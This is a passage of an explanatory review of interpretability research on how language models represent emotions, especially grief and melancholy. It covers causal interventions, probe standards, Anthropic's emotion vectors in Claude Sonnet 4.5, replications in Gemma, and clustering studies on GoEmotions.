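Defenders of a proposed representation often answer such criticism with causal tests. For example, the text "Ann and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" should continue with "Ann". A simple algorithm could solve such problems with one variable that records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher also runs it on the version in which Ann is the giver, then copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds the variable from that run into the original one. If the network now answers "Ben", as the algorithm predicts, the swap has worked. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that work.

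The variable may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher first needs a reversible map that gathers it into its own set of coordinates. Most studies allow only linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The assumptions include that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.

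Under these assumptions, the map can act as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation and looks up the value the variable should have. After the swap, it produces an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The swaps then succeed even if the network never computed the variable, because the map supplies the variable's value.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learned to name the right person. A non-linear map with eight layers reached near-perfect accuracy at every stage of the largest model's training, and even before training began. A researcher could use the same method to appear to confirm that an untrained network determines whether someone has died before it selects between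 the words of grief and melancholy.

Restricting the map to linear functions removes much of the problem. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own did. The non-linear map also failed when tested on names that were not in its training data. A causal claim about grief should therefore hold for new people, settings and kinds of loss. Linear maps still need a random baseline, because their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own.

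A linear map could miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear form, while an unrestricted map can find variables that aren't there. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model with a non-linear representation of a causal variable, although small recurrent networks do have them. Using only linear maps therefore seems to have missed little so far, but researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, which would not have found such cases.

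### What makes an internal state a representation

Even a direction that survives all these controls might be only a correlate of grief. In machine learning, people often call any activation a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word for a state whose content helps explain what a system does. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on their work to propose three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property:

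- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

Harding regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. A direction would meet the information condition for grief if it predicted which new passages were about grief, and did so better than a random network and a control for the passages' settings. To test use, a researcher would remove only this information and check whether the model became worse at a task that depends on it, such as answering a bereaved person. Steering towards melancholy should also produce a reply suited to melancholy, since garbled text would only show that the edit had damaged the model.

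The misrepresentation condition is less familiar. Suppose someone jokes about a dead laptop in the style of an obituary, the grief direction becomes active, and the model offers sincere condolences. If reducing the activation along that direction makes the model respond to the joke, the researcher can explain the failure by saying that the model mistakenly represented the message as grief. But the direction might represent solemn language about endings, in which case the representation was accurate. On Harding's account, the way later layers treat the input helps to settle which explanation is right. If they respond as they do to real bereavement, and the model performs worse as a result, that favours the explanation that the model mistook the joke for grief.

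*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation do not explain success or failure by themselves. It also argues that a general account should not tie representation to a particular task. Whichever definition is right, cases like the laptop joke are useful because they separate grief from the solemn language that usually accompanies it.

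### From a concept to a belief

A model can represent the concept of grief without representing that a particular person is grieving. The sentence "She was not grieving" may activate a grief direction because it mentions grief, but a belief based on that sentence should be that she was not grieving. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for belief-like internal states, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

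Accuracy requires a probe's readings to be mostly right where the model should know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this is not enough, using probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained to detect whether a model believed a statement. The training statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, adding negations reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The original probes had evidently relied on something that coincided with truth only in the original training statements.

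Testing for coherence, their second standard, would catch this error. Adding "not" to a sentence should reverse the reading, and paraphrasing the sentence should leave it unchanged. A combined sentence such as "she is grieving and he is relieved" should get a high reading only if both parts do. Coherence alone is also insufficient, because a reading that tracks "most Westerners believe this" could pass much the same logical checks as one that tracks "this is true".

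The third standard, uniformity, requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. A direction for grief found using novels should also work on obituaries, text messages and reports of a dead pet. If each kind of text needed its own direction, the network might have no common representation of grief. Herrmann and Levinstein cite results from Marks and Tegmark in which the direction for truth differed even between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, since better tools could reveal a common scheme behind directions that now look unrelated.

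The last standard, use, is close to Harding's but harder to test in the case of beliefs. A model that tracks whether someone is grieving might use that information to comfort them, change the subject or write a convincing lie, so researchers can't test for use by looking for one particular change in output.

A direction could pass all these tests and still be mislabeled. If the tests don't include passages about melancholy, homesickness and regret, researchers could label a direction "grief" when it represents sadness in general, as can happen with descriptions of neurons.

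## What emotion concepts look like inside language models

Emotion vectors are the most thoroughly studied candidates for an internal representation of grief or melancholy. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published the largest study, of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in April 2026. Their list of 171 emotion words includes "grief-stricken" and "melancholy", and similar words such as "sad", "heartbroken", "gloomy" and "nostalgic".

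### Building the vectors

For each emotion word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories about a character who felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, for a total of 205,200. The prompt banned the word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts. In one of the sad stories, a coach's chest feels hollow as she goes to tell a girl that she hasn't made the team.

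Every topic appeared with every emotion, so Claude had to write grief-stricken stories about a neighbour who wants to install a fence and calm ones about an eviction notice. This prevents the grief vector from representing hospitals or funerals just because the grief stories had sadder topics. It does not control for details Claude added to convey an emotion, such as trembling hands in stories about fear.

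The researchers ran the stories through the same model and recorded the residual stream at each layer. They averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, because the emotion might not be apparent before then. They then subtracted the average over all 171 emotions to get the emotion vectors.

The vectors sometimes responded to things that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions along which those activations varied most. They took enough of these directions (p₁, p₂ and so on, each of length one) to account for half of the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector v:

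cleaned vector = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − (v·p₂)p₂ − …

Suppose the stream has two numbers and the vector for grief is (2, 1). Neutral dialogues vary mainly along (0.6, 0.8), perhaps because some are more formal than others. The grief vector's projection on this neutral direction is 2·0.6 + 1·0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2·(0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the neutral direction, so a change in formality no longer affects the reading. Cleaning could also remove part of an emotion that lies along a neutral direction, but the main findings held with the uncleaned vectors too.

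Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

### Checks on other texts

A vector built from stories may represent only the way Claude writes stories. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore searched a large collection of unrelated documents and chat logs for the passages that activated each vector most strongly, and found that they illustrated the right emotion. This check is fairly weak because the researchers chose which examples to publish.

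The researchers also wrote 12 messages to the assistant that imply an emotion without naming it. The message for "desperate" comes from a user who has been unemployed for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. In the one for "surprised", a user's best friend of twenty years has confessed to inventing her life story. The researchers read the activations at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply begins, and these generally matched the vector for the intended emotion strongly. The "loving" vector was also active on all 12 messages, perhaps because the model was about to write a sympathetic reply.

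The best test varies only the dose, from safe to dangerous, in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain." In a related prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. Early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses, but in late layers the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 mg. Frightening words can't explain this result, because the two messages differ only in the number and the user sounds cheerful in both. The model must have combined the number with the name of the drug.

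### Valence, arousal and ten clusters

Sofroniew and colleagues found the principal components of the 171 vectors, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors differ most. The largest component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, so it resembles valence. The next separated outraged and playful states from serene and reflective ones, which resembles arousal. Psychologists have long used valence and arousal to describe human emotions.

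People had rated 45 of the words for pleasure and arousal in a 1977 study. For those words, position on the largest component had a correlation of 0.81 with the pleasure ratings, and position on the next component had a correlation of 0.66 with the arousal ratings. The ratings therefore account for about 66% of the variation in position on the first component and 44% on the second.

The two components account for about 27% and 14% of the variance among the emotion vectors (one caption in the paper gives 26% and 15%), so almost 60% lies outside the plane of valence and arousal. Two emotions that overlap on a plot of that plane could still be far apart in the full space.

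The researchers also sorted the vectors into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest average. One cluster contained joy, excitement and elation, another anger and hostility, and a third sadness, grief and melancholy. The researchers chose the number of clusters, so we can't tell from the shared cluster whether the model distinguishes grief from melancholy.

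Sofroniew and colleagues treated this geometry as a sanity check. They did not find it surprising, and expected that a simple embedding model applied to the same stories might produce something similar.

### The emotion that matters at the current word

The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current phrase or the one the model is about to write. This differs from human sadness after terrible news, which persists even while the person reads a cheerful sentence.

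On eight messages where the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, emotion readings at the end of the message had a correlation of only 0.11 with readings at the colon before the reply. When the model then wrote 20 tokens of each reply, readings at the colon predicted those during the reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The model seems to prepare the emotional tone of a reply before writing its first word.

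Context affects the readings, mainly in later layers. In one pair of prompts, a user says that things in their marriage have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes the same anniversary party. On the words about the party, the early-layer readings were nearly identical in the two versions, but the late-layer reading for "happy" was higher in the good marriage. Similarly, early layers responded to an emotion word whether or not the user denied feeling it, but in late layers the reading for a denied emotion fell to almost zero. These vectors therefore partly meet the requirement that a representation of someone's grief should distinguish "she was grieving" from "she was not grieving".

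The model can also retrieve a particular person's emotion from earlier in the text. After a sentence that described one friend as calm and another as upset, a later "her" referring to the calm friend reactivated the "calm" vector. Readings at that word were low in early layers, so the model probably used attention to retrieve the information from the earlier sentence.

In dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion. The two directions for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular. The same pattern appeared when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set was specific to the assistant. Testing whether the model represents a user's grief during its own reply would therefore require a different vector from the one built from stories.

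These results concern concepts of emotion and do not show that the model feels anything. The "terrified" vector became active on the words of a user who claimed to feel great, and the same vectors are active for users, fictional characters and the assistant. The researchers use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour that is modelled on that of emotional people and shaped by these representations. Steering with the vectors changed what the model did, but the researchers say explicitly that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience.

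### The failed probe for a lasting emotion

The story vectors might have missed a more permanent signal. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for one by training a probe on dialogues in which a character's emotion stayed fixed but did not always show in the character's words. The probe chose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
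|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues, so these scores may not show that the model keeps a record of emotions a speaker never expresses. When they ran the probe on ordinary documents, its readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings contained little recognisable emotion. The held-out test could not have revealed this problem because its dialogues came from the same source and had the same quirks.

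The failure does not prove that the model lacks a lasting state. The model could store one in a form that a linear probe cannot read. It might also not need one, since attention lets a transformer look up an earlier emotion whenever it becomes relevant.

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, report a seemingly opposite result. They trained probes on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and could still identify the emotion in a user's message from activations hundreds of tokens into the reply. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. But a reply to a frightened user will often be reassuring throughout, and a probe could detect the user's fear from that tone. The result is therefore compatible with emotion representations that concern only the current phrase. A probe that could distinguish users' moods even when the replies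 were worded identically would be better evidence of a lasting state.

### The replication in Gemma

Later in 2026, Hollowell published a replication on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones with the same prompt, topics and emotion words. In a check of 300 stories, 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. Hollowell followed the published procedure at layer 31 of 46, without adjusting the original choices to make the two models' results match.

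Much of the geometry also appeared in Gemma. The two largest components accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, and the correlation with human ratings was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. The original valence correlation was 0.81, but with only 45 words, the difference could easily be chance. Gemma is a base model from another company, so the arrangement can't depend on Anthropic's training or on teaching a model to be an assistant. It could still depend on Claude's style of fiction, because Claude wrote the stories in both studies.

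Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated, even though its correlation was slightly higher than the original, because the axis was not stable across layers or across different sets of emotions. With the direction of the axis held fixed, its correlation with arousal was 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and it became reliably positive only from layer 27. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. This probably explains why Sun and colleagues (2026), who studied about that many emotions, found a component for valence but none for arousal.

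A weighted combination of several components, fitted to human ratings of arousal, still reached a correlation of 0.89. So Gemma does represent how intense an emotion is, but not reliably on a separate axis.

Hollowell also measured how much of the geometry exists before any of the network's layers run. For this baseline, Hollowell made the vectors by averaging the embeddings of the words in the stories.

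| Measure | Word embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |

The full table of similarities between emotions had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the table at layer 31. The stories never name their emotions, but those about frightened characters share words like "pounding" and "trembling", and averaging the embeddings of such words is enough to put "afraid" near "scared". A sensible-looking map of emotions is therefore poor evidence that a model has computed anything about emotion. The dosage and negation tests are much better evidence, because averaged embeddings would hardly change between the two versions of a prompt.

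Zhang and Zhong found no emotional information in the embeddings. Accuracy was about 14% on seven categories, the same as guessing. They read only the last token of each message, while Hollowell averaged over most of a story. The two results don't conflict, because one token's embedding contains almost no information about the other words.

The clusters were less stable than the geometry. Hollowell ran k-means from 50 different random starting positions. The runs agreed with one another at 0.69 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. Their agreement with Anthropic's published clusters was almost as high, at 0.66, so most of the difference between Claude's clusters and Gemma's may come from the method rather than the models. Joy, anger and fear formed the most consistent groups. The low moods grouped less consistently, which is a reason not to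 read much into a cluster that contains both grief and melancholy.

### Where the vectors are most active

Hollowell found that most emotion vectors peak on tokens with no conceptual content (numbers, punctuation marks, white space and function words such as "the"). These tokens accounted for 51.5% of the emotion vectors' peaks, compared with 66% when Hollowell ran 200 random directions through the same procedure. The emotion vectors did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Much of the problem therefore comes from looking at extreme values, which would affect any direction.

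For 36 emotions, the number at the peak was the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which had replaced a person's name in a collection of chat logs. These emotions, which include gratitude and embarrassment, all concern how people see or relate to one another. The model may gather information about a person's feelings at their name, or the placeholder may produce unusual activations.

Vectors for similar emotions also peaked in the same places. Eight of the ten vectors for kinds of joy peaked on the same digit in the same document. The lists of top passages for sixteen kinds of fear had 320 entries in total but only 72 different peak tokens, and Hollowell says the group acts like one detector of racing hearts. This may be because Claude was prompted to convey emotions in the stories through physical sensations. Vectors for vague distress, such as "troubled", "unhappy" and "hurt", stood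 out least from ordinary text.

One of Anthropic's checks failed in Gemma. For the 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, the vector for the intended emotion never had the highest reading of the 171. When Hollowell subtracted each vector's average reading, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 for all 12 messages, but Hollowell added this correction after seeing the failure and did not count the result as a success. The test also took readings at the last token of the user's message, where they had been less informative in Claude too. Until someone repeats the test at a better token position, the only evidence that these vectors respond to unnamed emotions in a user's message comes from Claude.

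### Agreement across models and methods

Other groups have found similar structure without using Claude's stories. Choi and Weber used Reddit comments that people had written and labeled. They mapped the emotions at each layer and compared the maps with human ratings of valence and arousal. The maps matched the ratings better than maps with shuffled labels did in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, 17 of 32 in Mistral 7B and 34 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. However, they had asked each model to name the emotion in each comment and used only the comments it labeled correctly, about 19% for Gemma and about 14% for Mistral. The maps may therefore partly reflect the label the model was about to write.

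When one of the models mislabelled a comment, for instance by mistaking sadness for disappointment, the activation tended to lie nearer the boundary between the two emotions than the activations for correctly labelled comments did. This connects the geometry to the model's behaviour, which a match with human ratings alone would not do.

Reichman and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, studied text in several languages, including Hindi, German and Italian. According to Hollowell, they found a low-dimensional space that generalized across languages and model families. Its main axes resembled valence and dominance (how much a person feels in control). Valence appears in every study, while the next most important axis depends on the texts, the emotions and the model.

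Jeong (2026) reports in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* that differences in procedure can matter even more than differences between models. Jeong extracted vectors for 21 emotions, including "sad", "gloomy" and "brooding", from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then ranked all 210 pairs of emotions by similarity in each model and compared the rankings. With one fixed procedure, the rankings for five models from different developers or generations correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. The rankings for the base and assistant versions of the same model correlated at 0.918 or more, which is further evidence that the geometry comes from the original training on text.

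Jeong then compared different ways of extracting vectors from the same model, using stories that the model itself had generated. The versions differed in eight choices:

- the number of prompts
- the number of stories
- whether the model picked words at random
- the maximum length of the stories
- the token at which Jeong read the activations
- the layer
- the chat formatting
- the way of centring and scaling the vectors

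Agreement fell to between 0.02 and 0.03, or almost none, in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong therefore found far closer agreement between two models measured the same way than between two ways of measuring one model. The figure covers all eight choices together, so it doesn't show which of them lowered agreement.

Numerical precision also mattered. Running the models with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, with everything else unchanged, reduced agreement to 0.22 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. Hollowell found almost no difference between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers in Gemma, so the problem may be limited to coarse rounding.

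These results make it harder to know what a single emotion vector represents. Some procedures may mostly pick up noise, in which case their disagreement with better procedures wouldn't count against emotion vectors. Or a model may represent an emotion differently when it reads about someone else's feelings than when it writes in an emotional voice, as the separate directions for the two speakers in Claude suggest. Either way, if two studies disagree about how close grief is to melancholy, researchers would have to repeat both with the same procedure before concluding that the models differ.

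## Whether grief and melancholy are kept apart

Emotion vectors separate joy from fear easily. Grief and melancholy are harder to separate because both are kinds of sadness, and people do not always agree on which is which.

### How people tell them apart

Sigmund Freud drew the best-known distinction between grief and melancholy in "Mourning and Melancholia" (1917). Both conditions bring dejection and a loss of interest in the world, but a mourner knows who or what is gone, while a melancholic may not know and also suffers a collapse of self-regard. Freud's melancholia was an illness close to severe depression. In ordinary English, melancholy is usually milder, and the philosophers Emily Brady and Arto Haapala (2003) describe it as a reflective mood that is partly pleasant.

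Recent philosophers of grief also tie it to a particular loss. Michael Cholbi argues that we grieve for people in whom we have invested our identities, which would explain why a stranger's death rarely causes grief. Peter Goldie and Matthew Ratcliffe treat grief as a process that unfolds over months or years. If they are right, a short passage may not be enough to show that the person in it is grieving.

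A network could therefore separate the two emotions by representing whether the sadness concerns a particular loss, which is close to the distinction Freud and Cholbi had in mind. Or it could represent only that grief is usually more intense and less pleasant. It would then sort most passages correctly without representing anything specific to either emotion.

Psychologists call the ability to distinguish similar feelings emotional granularity. Diary studies measure it by having people rate several emotions many times over days or weeks. The more closely someone's ratings for "sad" and "angry" rise and fall together, the lower their granularity, so even in people, distinguishing two emotions is a matter of degree.

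People who label emotions in other people's writing have similar trouble, so a model that blurs neighbouring emotions is not necessarily doing worse than a person would. GoEmotions (Demszky and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of Reddit comments that annotators labeled with 27 emotions or as neutral. It leaves out emotions that were rare or hard to distinguish, but annotators still agreed relatively little on "nervousness". Clustering the annotators' judgments put the emotions into broad groups by sentiment.

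### Seven models and 36,308 comments

In November 2026 Iyer and colleagues used GoEmotions to compare the emotion a model outputs, the groups its activations form, and the labels a probe can recover from those activations. They studied seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. Of 43,410 comments, they kept the 36,308 with exactly one label. They prompted each model for the emotion in a comment and recorded the activation at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer.

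The models named emotions poorly. When they could answer with any word, they matched the annotators' label 8–16% of the time. With the list of labels in the prompt, the six larger models reached 20.6–26.5%. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 35%, since annotators gave that label to 12,823 of the comments. Some mismatches may have been only differences in wording. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, answered "Positive Emotional State" for a comment labeled "love", so it is unclear whether it failed to recognize love or described it loosely.

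To look inside the models, the researchers ran k-means on the activations, without using the labels, and varied the number of clusters from 2 to 35. They measured how well the clusters separated with the silhouette, which they averaged over all comments:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here *a* is a comment's average distance to the others in its own cluster, and *b* is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A value near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a value near 0 means the clusters hardly differ. In all seven models, the silhouette was highest with two clusters. These largely divided positive from negative comments, with a balanced accuracy of 78–84%, where guessing would give 50%. Neutral and ambiguous comments did not fit the division neatly.

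With 28 clusters, two comments with the same label shared a cluster only 14–18% of the time. Comments with different labels from the same family, such as grief and sadness, shared one 5–6% of the time, and comments with labels from different families about 3% of the time. The researchers also ranked all 378 pairs of labels by how often the models merged them. Fear and nervousness ranked in the top three pairs in every model, and grief and sadness ranked in the top eleven.

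The result for grief and sadness is weaker than its consistency suggests. It rests on the 39 comments with "grief" as their only label. The ranking of pairs also changed with a different clustering algorithm and distance measure. The median correlation between the old and new rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.69, depending on the model. And merging grief with sadness need not be a mistake, because grief is a kind of sadness. GoEmotions has no label for melancholy, so annotators probably labeled melancholy comments "sadness" or "disappointment", if they noticed an emotion at all. The study therefore can't show whether models merge grief with melancholy.

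The linear probes gave a more favourable picture. Iyer and colleagues trained them on 70% of the comments, tuned them on 15% and tested them on the remaining 15%. They scored the probes with macro F1. The F1 score for one label combines precision (the share of comments given that label that deserved it) with recall (the share of comments deserving the label that got it):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

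Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, so grief counts as much as neutral. Guessing each label as often as it occurs would score about 0.04 on the 28 labels. The table gives the ranges for the six larger models. Its last column shows how many clusters k-means needed to get within 5% of its best match with the labels.

| Labels | Model's own answer (macro F1) | Linear probe (macro F1) | Clusters needed |
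|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (27 emotions and neutral) | 0.208–0.289 | 0.360–0.404 | 13–15 |
| 7 (6 families and neutral) | 0.329–0.366 | 0.514–0.556 | 3–6 |
| 4 (sentiments) | 0.351–0.433 | 0.623–0.654 | 2–4 |

The probes recovered more information from the activations than the models' answers contained, even for the finest labels. Part of this advantage comes from training, because the probes learned the annotators' habits from thousands of labeled comments, while the models' prompts contained no examples. Iyer and colleagues call the pattern "overcompression" relative to the GoEmotions labels. The activations are organized mainly by broad differences in feeling, but the probes' success on new comments shows that they also contain finer information.

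The probe scores provide very little information about grief in particular, because the test set contained only about six grief comments. Missing all six instead of finding them all would lower a probe's macro F1 by at most 1/28, or about 0.036. The probes also chose among all the labels at once, and the researchers warn that such a test does not establish whether close pairs are separable. The study did not include a probe trained only on grief and sadness, which would test this.

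The study used only comments with a single label, which may matter too. Annotators could give a comment several labels, and someone who writes about a dead parent may well express both grief and sadness. These mixed cases might reveal the most about where one emotion ends and another begins.

The prompt also shaped the clusters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the match between clusters and labels in Llama 3.2 1B was 0.171 when the researchers asked the model to name the emotion, and 0.106 when they gave it only the comment. When they kept the question but averaged the activations over the words of the comment, the match fell to 0.045. The main results therefore describe a model that is about to name an emotion. A model that is only reading a sad comment may organize emotions differently.

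Among the seven models tested, the larger ones did not match the fine labels more closely, but none had more than 9 billion parameters. Iyer and colleagues cite Okawa and colleagues (2026), who found more complex hierarchies of emotion in the output probabilities of larger models. The largest current models might therefore separate neighbouring emotions better than these seven do.

### Why a probe can find what clustering misses

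It may seem odd that a network could contain a distinction that clustering does not find. An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that the average activation for grief and the average for melancholy are vectors of length one, with a cosine of 0.9. The distance between them is

√(1 + 1 − 2·0.9) = √0.2 = 0.447

Individual passages differ from the average for their emotion because their plots, styles and lengths vary. Suppose this variation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,608 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 27B.

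A probe can avoid nearly all of this noise because it uses only an activation's position along the line that joins the two averages. The midpoint is 0.224 from each average, or 2.24 standard deviations of the noise along that line. Noise moves an activation past the midpoint about 1.3% of the time, so the probe classifies almost 99% of passages correctly.

Clustering relies on the whole distance between passages, to which every dimension contributes. The total noise in one passage has a length of about 0.1·√4,608 = 6.8, which is 15 times the gap between the emotions. Two passages about grief are typically 9.600 apart, while a passage about grief and one about melancholy are typically 9.610 apart. Even if someone divided the passages perfectly by emotion, the silhouette would be only

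(9.610 − 9.600) / 9.610 ≈ 0.001

If joy pointed in exactly the opposite direction to grief, a passage about joy and one about grief would typically be 9.806 apart, which gives a silhouette of 0.021, about 20 times higher. A researcher who chose the number of clusters by silhouette would therefore divide the passages by valence, although a probe could read both distinctions.

The example somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because k-means could separate grief from melancholy in a collection that contained thousands of passages about them and varied systematically in no other way. The activations would then vary most with the difference between the two emotions. In real comments, valence and topic vary more than the kind of sadness, so the first clusters divide the comments by valence and topic.

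The 1.3% error rate also applies only if the researcher already knows the right direction, but in practice they have to estimate it from examples. With 39 passages for each emotion, the number of grief comments in GoEmotions, the error in the estimated difference would be more than three times as long as the difference itself. A probe built from that estimate would be wrong about 27% of the time. With 1,200 passages for each emotion, as in the study of Claude, the error rate would fall to about 3%. A probe that fails on a rare emotion may therefore have had too few examples, even if the network represents the emotion well.

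### What is known about this pair

There is little published evidence on grief and melancholy specifically. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found that one of ten clusters contained grief, melancholy and sadness. By the reasoning above, a probe might still distinguish grief from melancholy almost perfectly.

The evidence from Gemma 2 27B is similar. "Grief-stricken" and "melancholy" both belong to a cluster of 32 emotions that Hollowell calls "Low Mood and Depletion", which also includes "bored", "lazy", "nostalgic" and "worthless". "Grief-stricken" therefore shares a cluster with 31 of the other 170 emotions, or 18% of them. A shared cluster is little evidence that the model confuses two emotions, since by the same reasoning it would confuse grief with laziness.

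The cosine similarity of the grief and melancholy vectors would be more informative. Hollowell's paper gives this figure for some other pairs, such as 0.930 for "compassionate" and "kind", but not for this one. However, Hollowell released all 171 vectors at every layer in *Gemma Emotion Vectors*, so anyone could compute it on an ordinary computer. The release also includes vectors made only from the word embeddings of the stories. If grief and melancholy were less similar at layer 31 than in the embeddings, the network's layers would have moved them apart. Hollowell compared three pairs of near-synonyms in this way, and the layers moved the vectors in each pair closer together.

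A single cosine would still be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much the grief vector would change with a different set of stories. Suppose the grief and melancholy vectors had a cosine of 0.95. The difference between them could be due to chance if two grief vectors, each made from half of the grief stories, also had a cosine of 0.95, but it would be real if those two had a cosine of 0.999. The release contains one average vector per emotion at each layer, so checking this would require generating the stories again and rerunning the model.

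Hollowell's paper offers one hint that similar kinds of sadness can behave differently. Emotions with similar vectors usually became active on the same tokens in ordinary documents. The exceptions were mostly near-synonyms for unpleasant, low-arousal states, which tended to become active one at a time. Melancholy is such a state, though acute grief may not be. The paper does not list the pairs, so this is only a reason to look more closely at grief and melancholy.

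The marketing firm Dejan has posted coordinates for both emotions as part of *Gemotions* (2026), its replication of the Claude study on Google's Gemma 4 31B. They illustrate what a difference might look like:

| Emotion | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Grief-stricken | −2.10 | −1.14 |
| Melancholy | −1.78 | −1.58 |

The first component resembles valence, and the second runs from serene and nostalgic at the low end to stubborn and vindictive at the high end. On these components, melancholy is slightly less unpleasant than grief and closer to serenity, which fits the everyday meanings of the words. At layer 40, where the project did most of its analysis, the two components account for about 49% of the variance, so the emotions could also differ in ways the coordinates leave out. The project also ran the model with 4-bit numbers, and Jeong found that even 8-bit numbers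 can distort the geometry of emotions in smaller models.

The stories used to derive these coordinates are a bigger problem. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite wrote 1,000 for each emotion, and some of the "grief-stricken" ones are not about grief. In one, a student wanders through a city after a professor calls her work subpar. In another, a man looks at a cake for a celebration that won't take place. One of the "melancholy" stories, however, follows a daughter as she sorts through what her mother left behind, and another describes the air in a room as "heavy with unacknowledged grief". The instructions banned the name of the story's own emotion but not the names of similar emotions.

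A few mismatched stories would hardly affect an average over 1,000, but the original study's design encourages such mismatches. Only one of its 100 shared topics explicitly mentions a person who has died. The shared topics therefore leave out most of the losses people grieve, so a writer given a garden fence as the topic for a grief story must either invent a loss or make the character very sad. The resulting vector may represent severe sadness more than bereavement, and this applies to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 2 as well.

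### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would keep the topics matched but vary the presence of a death separately from the emotion. Writers would produce four kinds of passage, without using "grief", "melancholy" or close relatives such as "mourning":

| | Someone has died | Nobody has died |
|---|---|---|
| **Grief** | A widow clears out her husband's workshop | A man whose wife has left still sets out two cups |
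| **Melancholy** | A visitor wanders among the graves of strangers | A woman watches the rain from a train, sad for no reason she can name |

A representation that only detects death would separate the columns of this table, but separating the rows would require a representation closer to the emotions themselves. Each topic would appear in all four versions, so one workshop passage, for instance, would describe a man who has lost nobody and feels vaguely sad among his tools.

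Several people and several language models should write the passages, because a vector can depend on who wrote the text. The studies of Claude and Gemma 2 both used stories by Claude. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues extracted vectors from two smaller open models using two sets of machine-written stories. Valence was clear in both models, where its peak correlations with human ratings were 0.76 and 0.83. According to Hollowell, the peak correlations for arousal were only 0.17–0.21 with one set of stories but 0.41–0.45 with the other. Grief and melancholy differ partly in arousal, so a change of author could make them look closer together or further apart. The size of this effect is uncertain, because Hollowell also cites evidence that vectors from different datasets can be swapped with little loss.

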